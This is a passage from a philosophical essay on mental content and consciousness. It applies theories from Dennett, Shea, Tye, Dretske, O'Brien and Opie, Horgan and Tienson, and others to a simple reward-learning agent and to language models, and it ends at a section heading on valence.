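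The intentional stance picks out something that different learners share. A learner that updates V and a learner that counts its drops follow different rules, but both come to approach lights that bring juice. Dennett allows even a thermostat a very thin kind of belief, and he finds "no magic moment" between it and a system that really represents the world. He would presumably say the same of the single-cue learner. Its content is thin because we could connect the same mechanism to puffs of air without changing anything else. The stance is more useful with the Sokoban agent, because it lets us predict that the agent will usually get the boxes onto their targets, and we don't have to work through its network's calculations to do so.

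McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show mathematically why the existence of an intentional interpretation is not enough to establish that a system has intentional content. In their framework, an interpretation gives a system a goal and an environment that it believes it is in, and the interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal for reaching that goal in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. Any deterministic system even has an interpretation on which only its actual behaviour is optimal, because it believes that any departure would permanently destroy its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot yet be used to judge which interpretations are better, so it lacks the part of Dennett's view that rules out treating a lectern as a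 believer.

A system's behaviour can be consistent with more than one set of beliefs. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it has. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and is now in situation X. Otherwise it is in situation Y, where it needs a different action to succeed. It should act as if it were in Y, because its action can still matter only there. We can predict this behaviour by interpreting the agent either as believing that it is in Y, or as believing that it is probably in X and not caring about a second success.

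False beliefs are a further difficulty for the intentional stance. When we take this stance, we start by assuming that beliefs are mostly true, and Dennett says that each false one needs a special story. Bielecka and Miłkowski object that this gives us no systematic way to attribute unintended errors such as Alice's. Dennett can answer that her old, once-true belief about the bus is the special story. This answer works for Alice but is less helpful for a learner whose V is almost always somewhat wrong.

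### Internal states and the unity of an agent

Shea's account of representation is realist because it places content in a system's internal states, not in a pattern of behaviour. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, an April 2026 summary of a second paper, Shea draws a consequence for AI agents. Behaviour must already be fairly coherent if we attribute beliefs and goals because they make sense of it, but internal states that have their contents individually need not work together. Shea therefore argues that a realist account of agency must also require coherence.

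Shea uses "coherence" to mean, roughly, that an agent does not undermine its own aims. For example, someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to be respected by friends, and might achieve neither if the balance between these aims kept shifting. Shea thinks that coherence comes in degrees and that a system needs it more as its ways of pursuing goals become more complex, because its actions can then conflict in more ways. Engineers who want to build agents would therefore have to design or train them to be coherent.

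A learner with two lights shows how Shea's view differs from Dennett's. The light on the left predicts juice, and the light on the right predicts food. The learner keeps an accurate value for each but chooses a direction at random before every step, so it wanders between them and rarely reaches either. On Shea's view, the two values can still have content if they meet the usual conditions of tracking, use and function, even though the learner is a poor agent. On Dennett's view, we have little reason to say that it wants juice or food, since that would not help us predict where it goes.

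Another comparison keeps the behaviour the same but changes the internal mechanism. Suppose a twin of the single-cue learner keeps a list of past drops and omissions and looks up in a table how readily to approach. The table would need about 2.1 million entries to cover every sequence of up to 20 trials. The twin approaches exactly as the original does, so under the intentional stance both have the same beliefs. A realist can say the original has an estimate that the twin lacks.

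An experiment would distinguish the original from its twin. If we raise V from 0.6875 to 0.8 in the original, the original approaches a little more readily, and half of the change remains after the next trial. If we make the same change to the matching entry in the twin's table, the effect disappears on the next trial, because the twin looks up a different entry. Dennett could accept this result, since he treats the pattern in behaviour and any matching pattern inside the system as separate empirical matters. But explaining the result requires something beyond the pattern in behaviour, which a theory of internal states provides.

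The experiment would not settle Shea's dispute with Egan or with Hutto and Myin. Egan would explain the result by the different computations, and Hutto and Myin by the different causal structures. Neither explanation requires V to represent juice. Hutto and Myin go further and claim that causal explanations will be enough for all animal learning that came before social practices. The most useful test cases for this claim are therefore solitary animals that check one source of information against another, because a purely causal explanation of their learning is most likely to leave something out.

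## If experience is a kind of content

Suppose these objections fail and V does represent how likely juice is. Intentionalists think this bears on whether a high V feels like anything to the learner, because on their view what the learner feels, if anything, depends on what its states represent and how they represent it.

### The colour of an after-image

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) uses an afterimage to show why experience is a problem for anyone who thinks the mind is physical. Bertie sees a red flashbulb go off, and a green patch then seems to float in front of him. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green, so if he is experiencing a green thing, that thing seems not to be physical. Bertrand Russell accepted non-physical things of this kind and called them sense-data.

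Intentionalists answer that the green patch is an intentional object that does not exist, like the fountain of youth. Bertie's visual system represents a green blob at a certain place in the room, but there is no such blob. Green is a property of the blob he represents, not of his experience. Ordinary seeing, such as seeing a ripe tomato, works the same way, except that the tomato exists and really is red.

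The main argument for intentionalism is that experience seems to be *transparent*. In 1990 Gilbert Harman asked readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of their own visual experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including how it looks from where they stand. Similarly, someone who attends to their experience of a red tomato finds the tomato's apparent redness and no second redness in the mind. This seems to hold for hallucinations too. If you hallucinate a tomato beside a real one and they look exactly alike, the redness in each case seems to belong to a tomato, although one of the tomatoes does not exist.

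These examples make it plausible that experiences represent things, which few philosophers deny. Intentionalists need the stronger claim that nothing else contributes to phenomenal character. To reach it, they usually add that we could introspect any other mental feature of an experience, and that we never find one. Ned Block says he does find one, "mental paint", by which he means the features of an experience that do the representing, as brushstrokes do in a portrait. We also probably couldn't introspect everything that affects how an experience feels.

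Alex Byrne argues for intentionalism without relying on transparency. If two successive experiences have the same content, the world seems the same both times, so even a person with a perfect memory has no basis for noticing a difference. Byrne concludes that the experiences felt the same. Block holds that words like "looks" can describe either what an experience represents or how it feels. If "seems" has the same two meanings, Byrne has assumed that experiences that represent the same things must also feel the same.

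### From human experience to thermostats

The single-cue learner cannot introspect or notice that its experience has changed, so these arguments do not apply to it directly. They concern what human experience is. Even if they succeed, we still have to work out which other systems have states of the same kind.

A *reductive* intentionalist explains experience in terms of content, and explains content without mentioning experience, for example in terms of tracking and function. *Non-reductive* intentionalists agree that phenomenal character is a kind of content, but think we cannot fully describe that kind without mentioning experience. David Chalmers, for example, holds that experiences represent things in a special phenomenal manner, which no description of their function captures. V's history and role could settle whether the learner feels anything on a reductive theory, but not on Chalmers's,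 because they leave open whether V represents juice in the phenomenal manner.

Reductive intentionalists have to explain why so few representations feel like anything. A person can represent redness by writing "rouge" on a blackboard, but the blackboard does not experience red. A thermostat has a state that represents the temperature, at least in the derived sense. If content were enough for experience, thermostats would feel the cold and V would feel like something if it were about juice, which hardly anyone accepts. Macpherson, a critic of such theories, describes them as claiming that representational states are conscious experiences if they have "appropriate relations to the cognitive system". Intentionalists disagree about which relations are appropriate.

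Some human cases suggest that even visual representation is not enough. A daydreaming driver can stop at a red light without being aware of having seen it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most intentionalists would say that the driver saw the redness but did not notice it. If so, we should ask separately whether V has a sensory quality, as the driver's visual state does, and whether the learner is aware of it. Michael Tye and Fred Dretske, the two best-known reductive intentionalists, use "what it is like" for the quality itself, so their conditions concern only the first question.

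### Content that is ready to affect beliefs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* treats Tye's theory as the more developed of the two. Tye calls it PANIC, for "poised, abstract, non-conceptual, intentional content". A state must have intentional content, and that content must also meet three conditions:

- **Poised:** it is ready to affect beliefs and desires directly.
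- **Abstract:** it includes no particular object, so seeing a tomato and seeing its exact double can feel the same.
- **Non-conceptual:** the subject does not need concepts for what it represents, as when someone sees a shade of green that they have no concept of.

Blindsight illustrates the first condition. *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) describes people with damage to the visual cortex who can point to flashes of light in an area where they say they see nothing. Tye can say that their brains represent the flashes well enough to guide a guess, but this content is not ready to affect what they believe.

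If V has content, that content easily meets two of the conditions. It is abstract because nothing in V picks out one particular light, and it is non-conceptual because the learner has no concepts. But V is not poised, since the learner has no beliefs or desires for it to affect, and the thermostat fails this condition for the same reason.

This result depends on how much a state must do to count as a belief or desire. In the version with a thirst number, h, the product hV determines how strongly the learner approaches the light. If we count hV as a simple desire, V is poised to affect it and meets all of Tye's conditions. We might instead count V as a simple belief, since it lasts between trials and changes with the evidence. Then r, the signal that juice has arrived, is the state poised to affect that belief, so r would be the experience rather than V. Tye has reason to resist Dennett's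 suggestion that even a thermostat has a very thin kind of belief, because the thermostat's temperature reading might then be poised to affect that belief.

### Inherited functions and learned ones

Dretske's theory depends on where a state's function comes from. His *Experience as Representation* distinguishes conventional representations, such as speedometer readings, from natural ones, much as other philosophers distinguish derived from original content. If experiences represent anything, they are natural representations. This excludes the thermostat, because people gave it its function.

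In *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Skokowski explains that Dretske recognises two sorts of natural function. *Systemic* functions are inherited, and *acquired* functions come from learning. Dretske counts states that represent because of systemic functions as experiences, and those that represent because of acquired functions as thoughts, such as beliefs. The division has some appeal. A child and a musician may hear much the same sound when a trumpet plays, but only the musician has learned to recognise it as a trumpet. Dretske can say that they share an inherited way of representing sounds, and that the musician has added to it through learning.

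On this theory, some very simple creatures might have experiences. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, McIntyre (1999) discusses Dretske's example of a parasite that attaches to a host only if the host's surface is almost exactly 18°C. For Dretske, the quality of the parasite's experience is just the property of being at 18°C, so anyone who knows what that temperature is knows how the host feels to the parasite. McIntyre objects that water at a single temperature can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. An intentionalist could answer that one hand misrepresents the temperature, or that our hands represent something else, such as how fast they are losing heat.

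McIntyre also reports that Dretske requires a conceptual element in conscious experience, whereas Skokowski describes experience as non-conceptual. These accounts are compatible if experience uses no concepts but must supply information to a system that can form them. On that reading, the parasite would need some ability to learn before it could feel the host's temperature.

Suppose an animal uses the single-cue learner's rule. Its juice signal has an inherited function, so it is a good candidate for an experience, presumably the taste of juice. The state that registers the light has one function from evolution, to indicate the light, and another from learning, to indicate that juice is coming. So the animal sees the light and also has something like a belief about juice.

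V is harder to classify. On the strict reading of Dretske, it has no content of its own. But if an inherited mechanism can give new states functions, as Millikan holds, the animal may have inherited the ability to represent a chance of juice, even though learning set V to 0.6875 and attached it to this light. It is unclear whether such a state counts as an experience or a belief on Dretske's division.

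On Dretske's account, a purely learned state is never an experience, which is odd. Two animals could have physically identical states that respond to juice and affect behaviour in the same way. Suppose the first inherited its wiring, while the second's arose by accident during its life and was kept by learning because it was useful. The first animal would then taste the juice, but the second would have only something like a belief about it. Dretske was willing to accept results of this sort. McIntyre quotes his claim that two heads could be physically indistinguishable although only one is "the seat of thought and experience". This is much harder to accept about feelings than about beliefs, since we might agree that Swampman's thoughts are not yet about anything but still expect a burn to hurt him.

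Dretske's account has equally odd implications for artificial networks. The Sokoban agent acquired its states representing future pushes through training. If training counts as learning, the agent might have beliefs about boxes but no experiences, since it inherited nothing. By contrast, selection shaped the networks of the small simulated agents that caught falling blocks. If simulated selection can supply systemic functions, a few logic gates might meet Dretske's condition on where experiences get their functions. Only his further requirement that experiences serve a system that forms concepts would then rule them out.

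Dretske could avoid the result about the two animals by letting learned functions support experience as well. But he would then need another way to distinguish experiences from beliefs, perhaps one like Tye's.

### Experience as a stable pattern of activity

O'Brien and Opie propose a *vehicle theory*, in which consciousness depends on the kind of physical state that carries a content. They contrast it with *process theories*, in which consciousness depends on what the brain does with a content. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

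O'Brien and Opie distinguish two ways in which a neural network can hold information. The connection weights store everything the network has learned, and each weight contributes to storing many different items. When the network responds to an input, it settles into a stable pattern of activation, which has just one content. O'Brien and Opie call information in this second form *explicit*. They claim that every conscious experience is identical to a stable pattern in a network of neurons, and that what the experience is like consists in the information the pattern carries. The weights can do the brain's unconscious work because they guide processing without their information becoming explicit. A theory that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols cannot equate conscious experience with explicit information in this way, because it needs many explicit symbols to do unconscious work.

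A pattern is stable when the neurons in a network fire at constant rates together, probably for some tens of milliseconds. O'Brien and Opie argue that a network has no definite pattern that could have content until it settles. Neurons fire at random in dreamless sleep, which would explain why we experience nothing then.

On this theory, a person's consciousness at any moment is a collection of many small experiences that arise in different parts of the brain. O'Brien and Opie cite a woman who could no longer see motion after damage to one area of her cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, but she could still hear and feel movement, and other aspects of her sight seemed normal. Her case fits their theory, but it does not count much against process theories, because damage to the area that detects motion would also leave the brain with no information about visual motion to broadcast.

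The theory faces a serious problem if people have explicit representations that they do not experience. In a 1972 experiment, people paraphrased ambiguous sentences played in one ear, while material played in the other ear favoured one of the meanings. This material influenced their paraphrases, but afterwards nobody could report anything systematic about it. O'Brien and Opie reply that the listeners may have heard the material briefly and then forgotten it, and that the effect did not appear in later experiments with better control of attention. That is a good reason to doubt this experiment, but O'Brien and Opie have to explain away every convincing result of this kind, including those from blindsight.

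For the single-cue learner, the verdict depends on the hardware:

| How the learner stores V | Verdict on O'Brien and Opie's theory |
|---|---|
| As binary digits in an ordinary computer | No experience, because there is no pattern across physically connected units |
| As the strength of a connection between two units | No experience of V, because connections store information without making it explicit |
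| As steady activity across a real network while the light is on | An experience, if the pattern has content |

All three learners could follow the same rule and approach the light in the same way. Dennett and Westbury objected that stability in a simulated network should be as good as stability in a physical one. O'Brien and Opie replied that a simulated pattern is no more a pattern than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. In a physical network, connected units continuously affect each other, whereas a program updates a list of numbers. The difference is real, but O'Brien and Opie do not make clear why experience should depend on it.

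Other critics thought the theory attributed experience too easily. Perner and Dienes argued that someone could easily build a stable network from electronic chips, and that it would be no more conscious than a thermostat. Gilman asked whether a stable network of 28 cells in a dish would be conscious, and if so, of what. O'Brien and Opie accept that an artificial network would have experiences if it had all the features of neural networks that matter for computation, but they do not say whether chips could provide those features. They also require a pattern to have content, by which they mean that relations among a network's patterns must match relations among things in the world. They suggest that this requirement sets some minimal limits, but do not say whether 28 cells would be enough.

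O'Brien and Opie point out that other theories also have trouble saying where consciousness begins. A process theorist, for example, has to say how widely the brain must broadcast a content before it becomes conscious. But a process theorist can leave that threshold vague and still say that 28 cells in a dish fall well short of it, which O'Brien and Opie cannot easily do.

### Inverted Earth

Intentionalism is false if the content of an experience can change while its phenomenal character stays the same. Block describes a case in which this seems to happen. Inverted Earth is just like Earth except that its colours are swapped. Its sky is yellow, and its inhabitants speak what sounds like English, but their word "blue" means yellow. Scientists knock out a man from Earth, fit him with colour-inverting lenses, and take him there. Because the lenses cancel the swap, the yellow sky looks blue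 to him, and he notices nothing unusual.

At first he is wrong about the colour of the sky. Block argues that after enough time on the planet, his words and thoughts will come to be about the colours around him, and his visual states will come to represent the sky as yellow. Yet the sky seems to have looked the same to him throughout.

One reply is that only the meanings of his words would change. A theory that bases visual content on inherited functions supports this, because moving to another planet does not change anyone's ancestry. A second is that experiences also have a *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside the head and so stays the same. Dretske, Tye and William Lycan have defended a third reply, that the way the sky looks would change too.

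Lycan and Tye argue that the man would not notice such a change, because the contents of his memories would change as well. When he thinks that the sky looks as "blue" as it did thirty years ago, he now means yellow, and his memory is false. Critics ask how a colour experience could change gradually from blue to yellow without becoming green on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that beliefs raise the same puzzle, since a belief about blue would not become a belief about yellow by first being about green. These replies make the position consistent, but it still implies that a person's experience could change completely without their being able to tell.

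A similar case is possible for the single-cue learner. Suppose puffs of air, instead of juice, start to follow the light, and somebody replaces the juice sensor with one that registers each puff as 1. The learner's calculations do not change. If V's content depends on what V tracks and on what has kept it in use, V could gradually come to be about puffs. If a high V felt like something, anyone who gives the third reply would have to allow that the feeling could change too.

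### Blurred vision and moods

When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, everything looks blurred, but they do not take the world to have fuzzy edges. The blur seems to belong to the experience rather than to what it represents. Tye replies by distinguishing this case from seeing a blurry painting. Someone looking at the painting sees its fuzzy edges and exactly where they are, while a short-sighted person looking at a sharp object gets less information, because their experience places its edges only within broad limits. On this account, blurred vision has less definite content, much like the ranges that Beck uses for our rough sense of number. This explains the difference between the two cases, but critics can still say that the blur itself seems to be a feature of the experience.

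Undirected moods are a harder case. Elation, depression and anxiety can seem to be overall states of a person that don't represent anything. Intentionalists could limit their theory to perception, but then it wouldn't explain how moods feel. Tye and Lycan argue instead that moods represent something very general. Elation might represent a person's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and anxiety might represent that something bad is about to happen. A learning system could also have a state with such general content. If it kept one running average of its rewards from hundreds of cues, that average would be about how rich its surroundings were, not about any particular cue.

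The harder objection is that such contents, even if moods have them, seem to be a small part of how moods feel. Two people can both represent that something bad is about to happen, but only one may feel anxious. Lycan answers that sensory qualities are only part of how some states feel. In the case of pain, he attributes the awfulness to what the state does, such as distracting the person and making them want it to stop. An intentionalist could say the same about anxiety. This account is plausible and requires nothing non-physical, but accepting it means giving up the claim that content fixes the whole of phenomenal character. If it is right, two learners whose values represent the same chance of juice could still feel different if those values affect the rest of each learner differently.

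## If content depends on experience

An intentionalist can decide that V represents the chance of juice and then ask whether V feels like anything. Phenomenal intentionality theory reverses that order. As Kriegel explains in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, its guiding idea is that aboutness originates in a certain kind of experience, and that anything else that is about something, such as a word or a picture, gets its aboutness from that kind of experience.

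The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims of different strength, which give different verdicts on the single-cue learner if it feels nothing.

| Form | Claim | Verdict on an unconscious learner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A state has content only through its own phenomenal character | V has no content |
| Moderate | A state has content through its own phenomenal character or, at least partly, through other states that have content in that way | V has content only if it is suitably related to conscious states |
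| Weak | Some states have content through their own phenomenal character | V may have content of its own |

Few philosophers hold the strong form. It is hard to reconcile even with ordinary beliefs, which people keep while thinking about something else. Some defenders, including Galen Strawson, reply that such a belief is only a disposition to have conscious thoughts and has no content itself. On that view, V would have no content between trials even in a conscious animal, because the animal would merely be storing it.

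Most defenders hold the moderate form. The weak form is much less controversial, and intentionalists accept it too, since they think an experience of red itself has content.

### Two theses against separatism

Separatists think that a pain has a feel but no content, and that a belief has content but no feel. This division suited philosophers who hoped to explain aboutness through causes and functions and leave experience for later. Horgan and Tienson (2002), who named separatism, reject both claims.

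Their first thesis is that sensory states have content inseparable from their feel. When someone bites into an apple, the smoothness, crunch and taste all seem to belong to one object in the hand and mouth. Even a pain seems to be somewhere in the body, which is how a person can feel pain in an amputated limb.

The second thesis is that conscious thoughts have a feel inseparable from their content. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about guests or about going to see them. The words sound the same either way, but Horgan and Tienson say that the experience of hearing them differs with the meaning. They also think that wondering whether rabbits have tails feels different from believing that they do.

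Critics attribute these differences to mental images and inner speech. Horgan and Tienson reply that someone in a workshop can reach for a tool, thinking that it is in the cabinet, while using words only for a conversation about philosophy. The philosopher Robert Wilson experimented on himself by thinking that George Bush was president, first with images and sounds from a speech in mind, and then, after wandering around the room, without any such images or sounds. If he described this correctly, the same content can come with different feels. That is a problem for the second thesis, but content could still depend on feel if different feels can produce the same content.

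To show that experience is enough for content, Horgan and Tienson imagine a creature whose experiences are exactly like yours throughout its existence. It may be a brain in a vat, with no body and no contact with the things it seems to see. When you see a picture hanging crooked, it has the same experience. That experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the creature. The creature can even have the experience of checking the picture with a level. So its experience has an accuracy condition, although no picture has ever affected the creature.

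An intentionalist can agree that content and feel always go together but say that the content produces the feel. Brie Gertler made this objection to a similar argument by Charles Siewert. Even if Horgan and Tienson are right, they have established only the weak form, that experience is one source of content, and not that it is the only source.

### The argument from determinacy

Defenders of the moderate form therefore need a reason to think that nothing else could do the job. Many of them argue as follows:

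1. Physical facts, including facts about causes, functions and behaviour, leave open what a state is about.
2. Some states are nevertheless about one thing and not another.
3. Something other than those facts must therefore settle what these states are about.
4. Experience can settle it, because thoughts about different things feel different.

W. V. Quine gave the best-known example for the first premise. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and feet that are still attached. Whatever a rabbit causes, its attached parts cause too, so a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or their parts. Saul Kripke's example is "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit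 both "plus" and "quus".

The frog's rival contents pose the same problem, but nobody can ask the frog what it has in mind. Horgan and Tienson think we can answer in our own case. They call it "plainly false" that there is no fact about whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of collections of rabbit parts, because in their view the two thoughts feel different.

The first premise has to cover *all* the physical facts, because otherwise the Martian might have overlooked the relevant one. Adam Pautz objects that this commits the argument's supporters to a very strong claim, that the mind is not wholly physical. If experience settles something that the physical facts leave open, then the physical facts do not settle experience either. Anyone who thinks the mind is wholly physical must therefore reject one of the premises, and Quine himself rejected the second.

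Feel probably does not settle reference any better. Horgan and Tienson describe two men, Alfred and Bertrand, who are looking at different barns. Each says, "That's an old barn." Their experiences might be exactly alike, yet their statements are about different barns. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference requires a relation to the actual thing. For them, experience determines what would satisfy the thought, in this case a real barn in front of the thinker, and the surroundings determine which barn that is. This account is reasonable, but it means that feel alone does not settle which object a thought is about.

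*Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality* raises a more basic difficulty. Phenomenal character seems to be purely qualitative, and it is unclear what a quality has to do with having content. Defenders can answer that some feels are already *of* something, such as the experience of thinking about rabbits. But then explaining the content by the feel comes close to saying that the thought is about rabbits because it is an experience of thinking about rabbits.

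Suppose V felt like something to the learner, perhaps a warmth that grew as V rose. At 0.6875 the warmth would be fairly strong, but nothing about that feeling would make it a record of past drops rather than an estimate of the chance of juice. A feeling of *expecting* juice would favour the estimate, but that description already gives the feeling a content. Even if the way a detailed human thought feels settles its content, a simple feeling might do nothing to settle V's.

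V could also have indeterminate content. The second premise relies on our knowledge of our own thoughts, and we have no such knowledge of V. Even if there is no fact about whether V is a record of past drops or an estimate of the chance of juice, V could still be wrong. If a memory fault changed V from 0.6875 to 0.1, V would be too low on both readings. The question of whether V is wrong lacks an answer only when the readings disagree, as they do about 0.6875 itself. The determinacy argument may therefore show that an unconscious V lacks the precise content of a human thought, but it does not show that V has no content.

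### States that could become conscious

John Searle reached a version of the moderate form by a different argument. He started from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Ava, for example, can think of the same planet as the evening star or as the morning star. Searle called this the state's *aspectual shape*. He argued that no facts about unconscious processes could give a state one aspectual shape rather than another, so an unconscious state can have one only if it is a disposition to have conscious states. Kriegel quotes Searle's conclusion, which Searle called the *connection principle*, from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992): "every unconscious intentional state is at least potentially conscious".

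A sleeper's belief that grass is green meets this requirement because the sleeper can wake up and consciously think so. V does not meet it in a machine that cannot have experiences. In a rat, whether V meets it depends on what "potentially conscious" means. The rat presumably never becomes aware of a stored number, but the number might dispose it to consciously expect juice when the light comes on. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no reading of "potentially conscious" makes Searle's principle both plausible and a threat to the unconscious representations of cognitive science.

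Searle's other premise, that every intentional state has an aspectual shape, may exclude V because V does not obviously present juice in any particular way. Making the learner conscious would not by itself change that. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle had built consciousness into the idea of aspectual shape. Martin Davies suggested that Searle might be right about one kind of aboutness, while cognitive science deals with another kind that does not need consciousness. V would then be a candidate for the second kind.

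Human beliefs also raise a problem for the link to conscious thought. Christopher Peacocke objected that a state that causes conscious thoughts is a belief only if the right behaviour goes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who claims and consciously thinks that they are not sexist, but behaves in sexist ways. We would naturally say that this person has unconscious sexist beliefs. Their conscious thoughts do not express those beliefs, so behaviour seems to count for more than a disposition to think something.

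### An ideal interpreter

Kriegel holds instead that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything, including what every creature experiences, except the contents that its own attributions settle. Attributing a content is a conscious act, so the content still comes from experience, but the interpreter's rather than the learner's. Since the interpreter only has to be possible, V could have content even if the learner felt nothing and nobody ever studied it.

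It is less clear which content the interpreter would choose. According to Orlando's (2012) review of Kriegel's *The Sources of Intentionality*, the interpreter follows a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make a creature's states accurate and its behaviour reasonable. For V these aims conflict. V is exactly accurate if it is a record of past drops, but approaching the light is more reasonable if V is about juice still to come. The interpreter also has the same physical facts about V as the Martian, and an unconscious learner has no experiences to add to them. The interpreter may therefore have to leave V's content open if those facts don't settle it.

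Kriegel suggests that the interpreter might notice what a state tracks and attribute content on that basis. Orlando objects that the interpreter then seems to contribute nothing. Either the causal relations make V about the juice or the act of interpretation does, but Kriegel cannot claim both. If the interpreter only reports what V tracks, a tracking theory would give V the same content without an interpreter.

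Other defenders of the moderate form, including Horgan and Tienson, explain a state's content by its connections with conscious states in the same mind. If a rat consciously sees the light and tastes the juice, its V could have content because it links the two experiences. A machine with no conscious states could run the same rule with the same numbers, but its V would have no content of this kind. At most, its V would derive content from the conscious thoughts of the engineer who labelled it.

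### Unconscious perception

Cognitive science describes many unconscious states as representations. When someone reaches for a cup, a brain pathway called the dorsal stream helps guide the hand, and its states seem to represent where the cup is without feeling like anything. People also unconsciously work out the grammatical structure of sentences they hear. If such states have content of their own, the strong form is false, and defenders of the moderate form have to show that this content comes partly from conscious states.

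Some defenders, including Searle and Angela Mendelovici, deny that these states have content. Mendelovici, like George Graham, Horgan and Tienson, thinks this does not undermine the science. Everyone can agree that the dorsal stream tracks the cup and guides the hand, and that it is useful to treat its states *as if* they represented the cup's position. But the hand sometimes misses the cup because the state was off by a few centimetres. If describing the state as inaccurate helps to explain the miss, critics of this view can fairly ask what real content would add to the explanation.

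David Bourget and David Pitt suggest instead that some of these states may feel like something, although the person is not aware of the feeling. This would save even the strong form of the theory, but it would also make the theory very hard to test, since a person's sincere report of seeing nothing would no longer be good evidence that there was no experience. We also could not rule out a similar feeling in the single-cue learner.

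Bourget also defends a third reply, that the content of some unconscious states derives from the conscious mind they serve. He argues that if we took the low-level systems with these states out of the organism, their states would no longer seem to be about anything. The single-cue learner is much like such a system on its own, so Bourget's argument counts against its having content. But the argument depends on this impression, which a supporter of teleosemantics could explain by saying that a part removed from an organism has lost the function that gave its states their content.

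### When things matter to the learner

Defenders of the theory usually say that content requires awareness of what a state is about. Anderson (2017), in *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, asks whether it might instead require feelings that are good or bad. He starts from a robot called Frp, which the philosopher William Robinson imagined in 1992. Frp can find a pharmacy on a map, take the right buses, pay for a prescription and bring it home. Robinson thought that Frp's words had content, but that without sensations or feelings its actions had no point *for it*. Anderson wonders whether a creature's states have content because its actions have a point for it.

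He describes two creatures to separate the two kinds of experience. Aval is conscious of what it perceives and believes, but nothing feels good or bad to it, and it doesn't care whether its beliefs are true. Algedon has pleasures and pains, joy and despair, but it perceives and reasons by unconscious computation. If its memory contains a sentence that means its dog Scruffy enjoys being its pet, it feels happy, though it is never aware of that meaning.

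On the usual theory, Aval's states have content and Algedon's do not. The boldest alternative Anderson considers is the reverse. He admits he may end up rejecting the claim that Aval lacks content, and it does seem strange to say that a creature consciously aware that it is raining has no thought about rain. He finds it more defensible to say that either kind of experience is enough for content and neither is necessary.

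Suppose the single-cue learner has no awareness of the light or the juice, but feels pleasure when the light comes on, and feels more when V is higher. V then matters to the learner in Anderson's sense, because the learner's good feeling responds to V. If the learner felt pleasure only when juice arrived, whatever V was, V would not matter to it in this way. But the pleasure at the light would be the same whether V was about past drops or the chance of juice. Valence therefore can't replace awareness in the determinacy argument, and a critic can say that Algedon's happiness shows only that a meaningless symbol has triggered a good feeling.

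Anderson had earlier tried to connect content with moral status in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson 2012). In the paper's example, an unconscious robot called Robby mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. Its owner moves it to another planet, where its C1 detectors happen to respond to an industrial solvent, C2. He then fits a device that changes "C1" to "C2" in what Robby says, and another that changes "C2" to "C1" in what it hears. Robby seems to want C2 if the devices are part of it, but may still want C1 if they are not, and Anderson sees no principled way to decide.

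Anderson contrasts Robby with Sally, a neighbour who is kidnapped and tricked into mining C2 while believing she is at home growing flowers. Fitting Sally with similar devices would not give her a desire for C2. Anderson concludes that a machine's states can have content of their own only if we owe the machine moral concern. But the obvious reason to say that Sally wants flowers is that she is aware of wanting to grow them. If Aval were in her place, it would also believe it was growing flowers, although nothing would feel good or bad to it. Sally's case therefore supports awareness of content more than it supports valence.

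### Whether consciousness would give a language model meaning

Philosophers have recently extended the same dispute to large language models. *No Consciousness?* (Masi, 2026) argues that there is no meaning without consciousness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) rejects the assumption that understanding requires conscious experience, and distinguishes the structure of meaning from conscious access to it.

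Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model might produce sentences that meant nothing to it. He imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs mean something only to people who can read them. On his account, a model's states would have meaning of their own only if the model had commitments that could be correct or incorrect for the model itself.

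This is a good objection to the view that any experience at all would make a model's words meaningful. It is less of a problem for Horgan and Tienson, who never claimed that. The copier's experiences still have content, since they represent the shapes of the signs and can be wrong about them. But the copier lacks the experience of *understanding* the signs, which is the experience that matters on Horgan and Tienson's view. A conscious model could likewise have some experiences but none of understanding its own sentences.

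Others think models lack the right intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They add that people can still learn true things from the outputs. So the fact that a sentence informs its readers is not evidence that it means anything to the model.

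The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod takes the opposing view, that content does not require experience. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to language and argues that a model's words are about things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if this is right, it does not justify attributing mental properties to the model.

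## Whether good and bad feeling is a graded state with content

A burn can hurt a little or a lot, and the pain seems to be in the finger. Pleasure and pain therefore seem to be felt states that vary by degree and are directed at something. The goodness or badness of such a feeling is its *valence*. Reward learners have numbers that also vary by degree and seem to represent things as better or worse. In the single-cue learner, valence might correspond to the reward r, the value estimate V or the prediction error. Theories of valence disagree about which of these matches best, and a state could match perfectly without feeling like anything.

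### What makes a burn unpleasant

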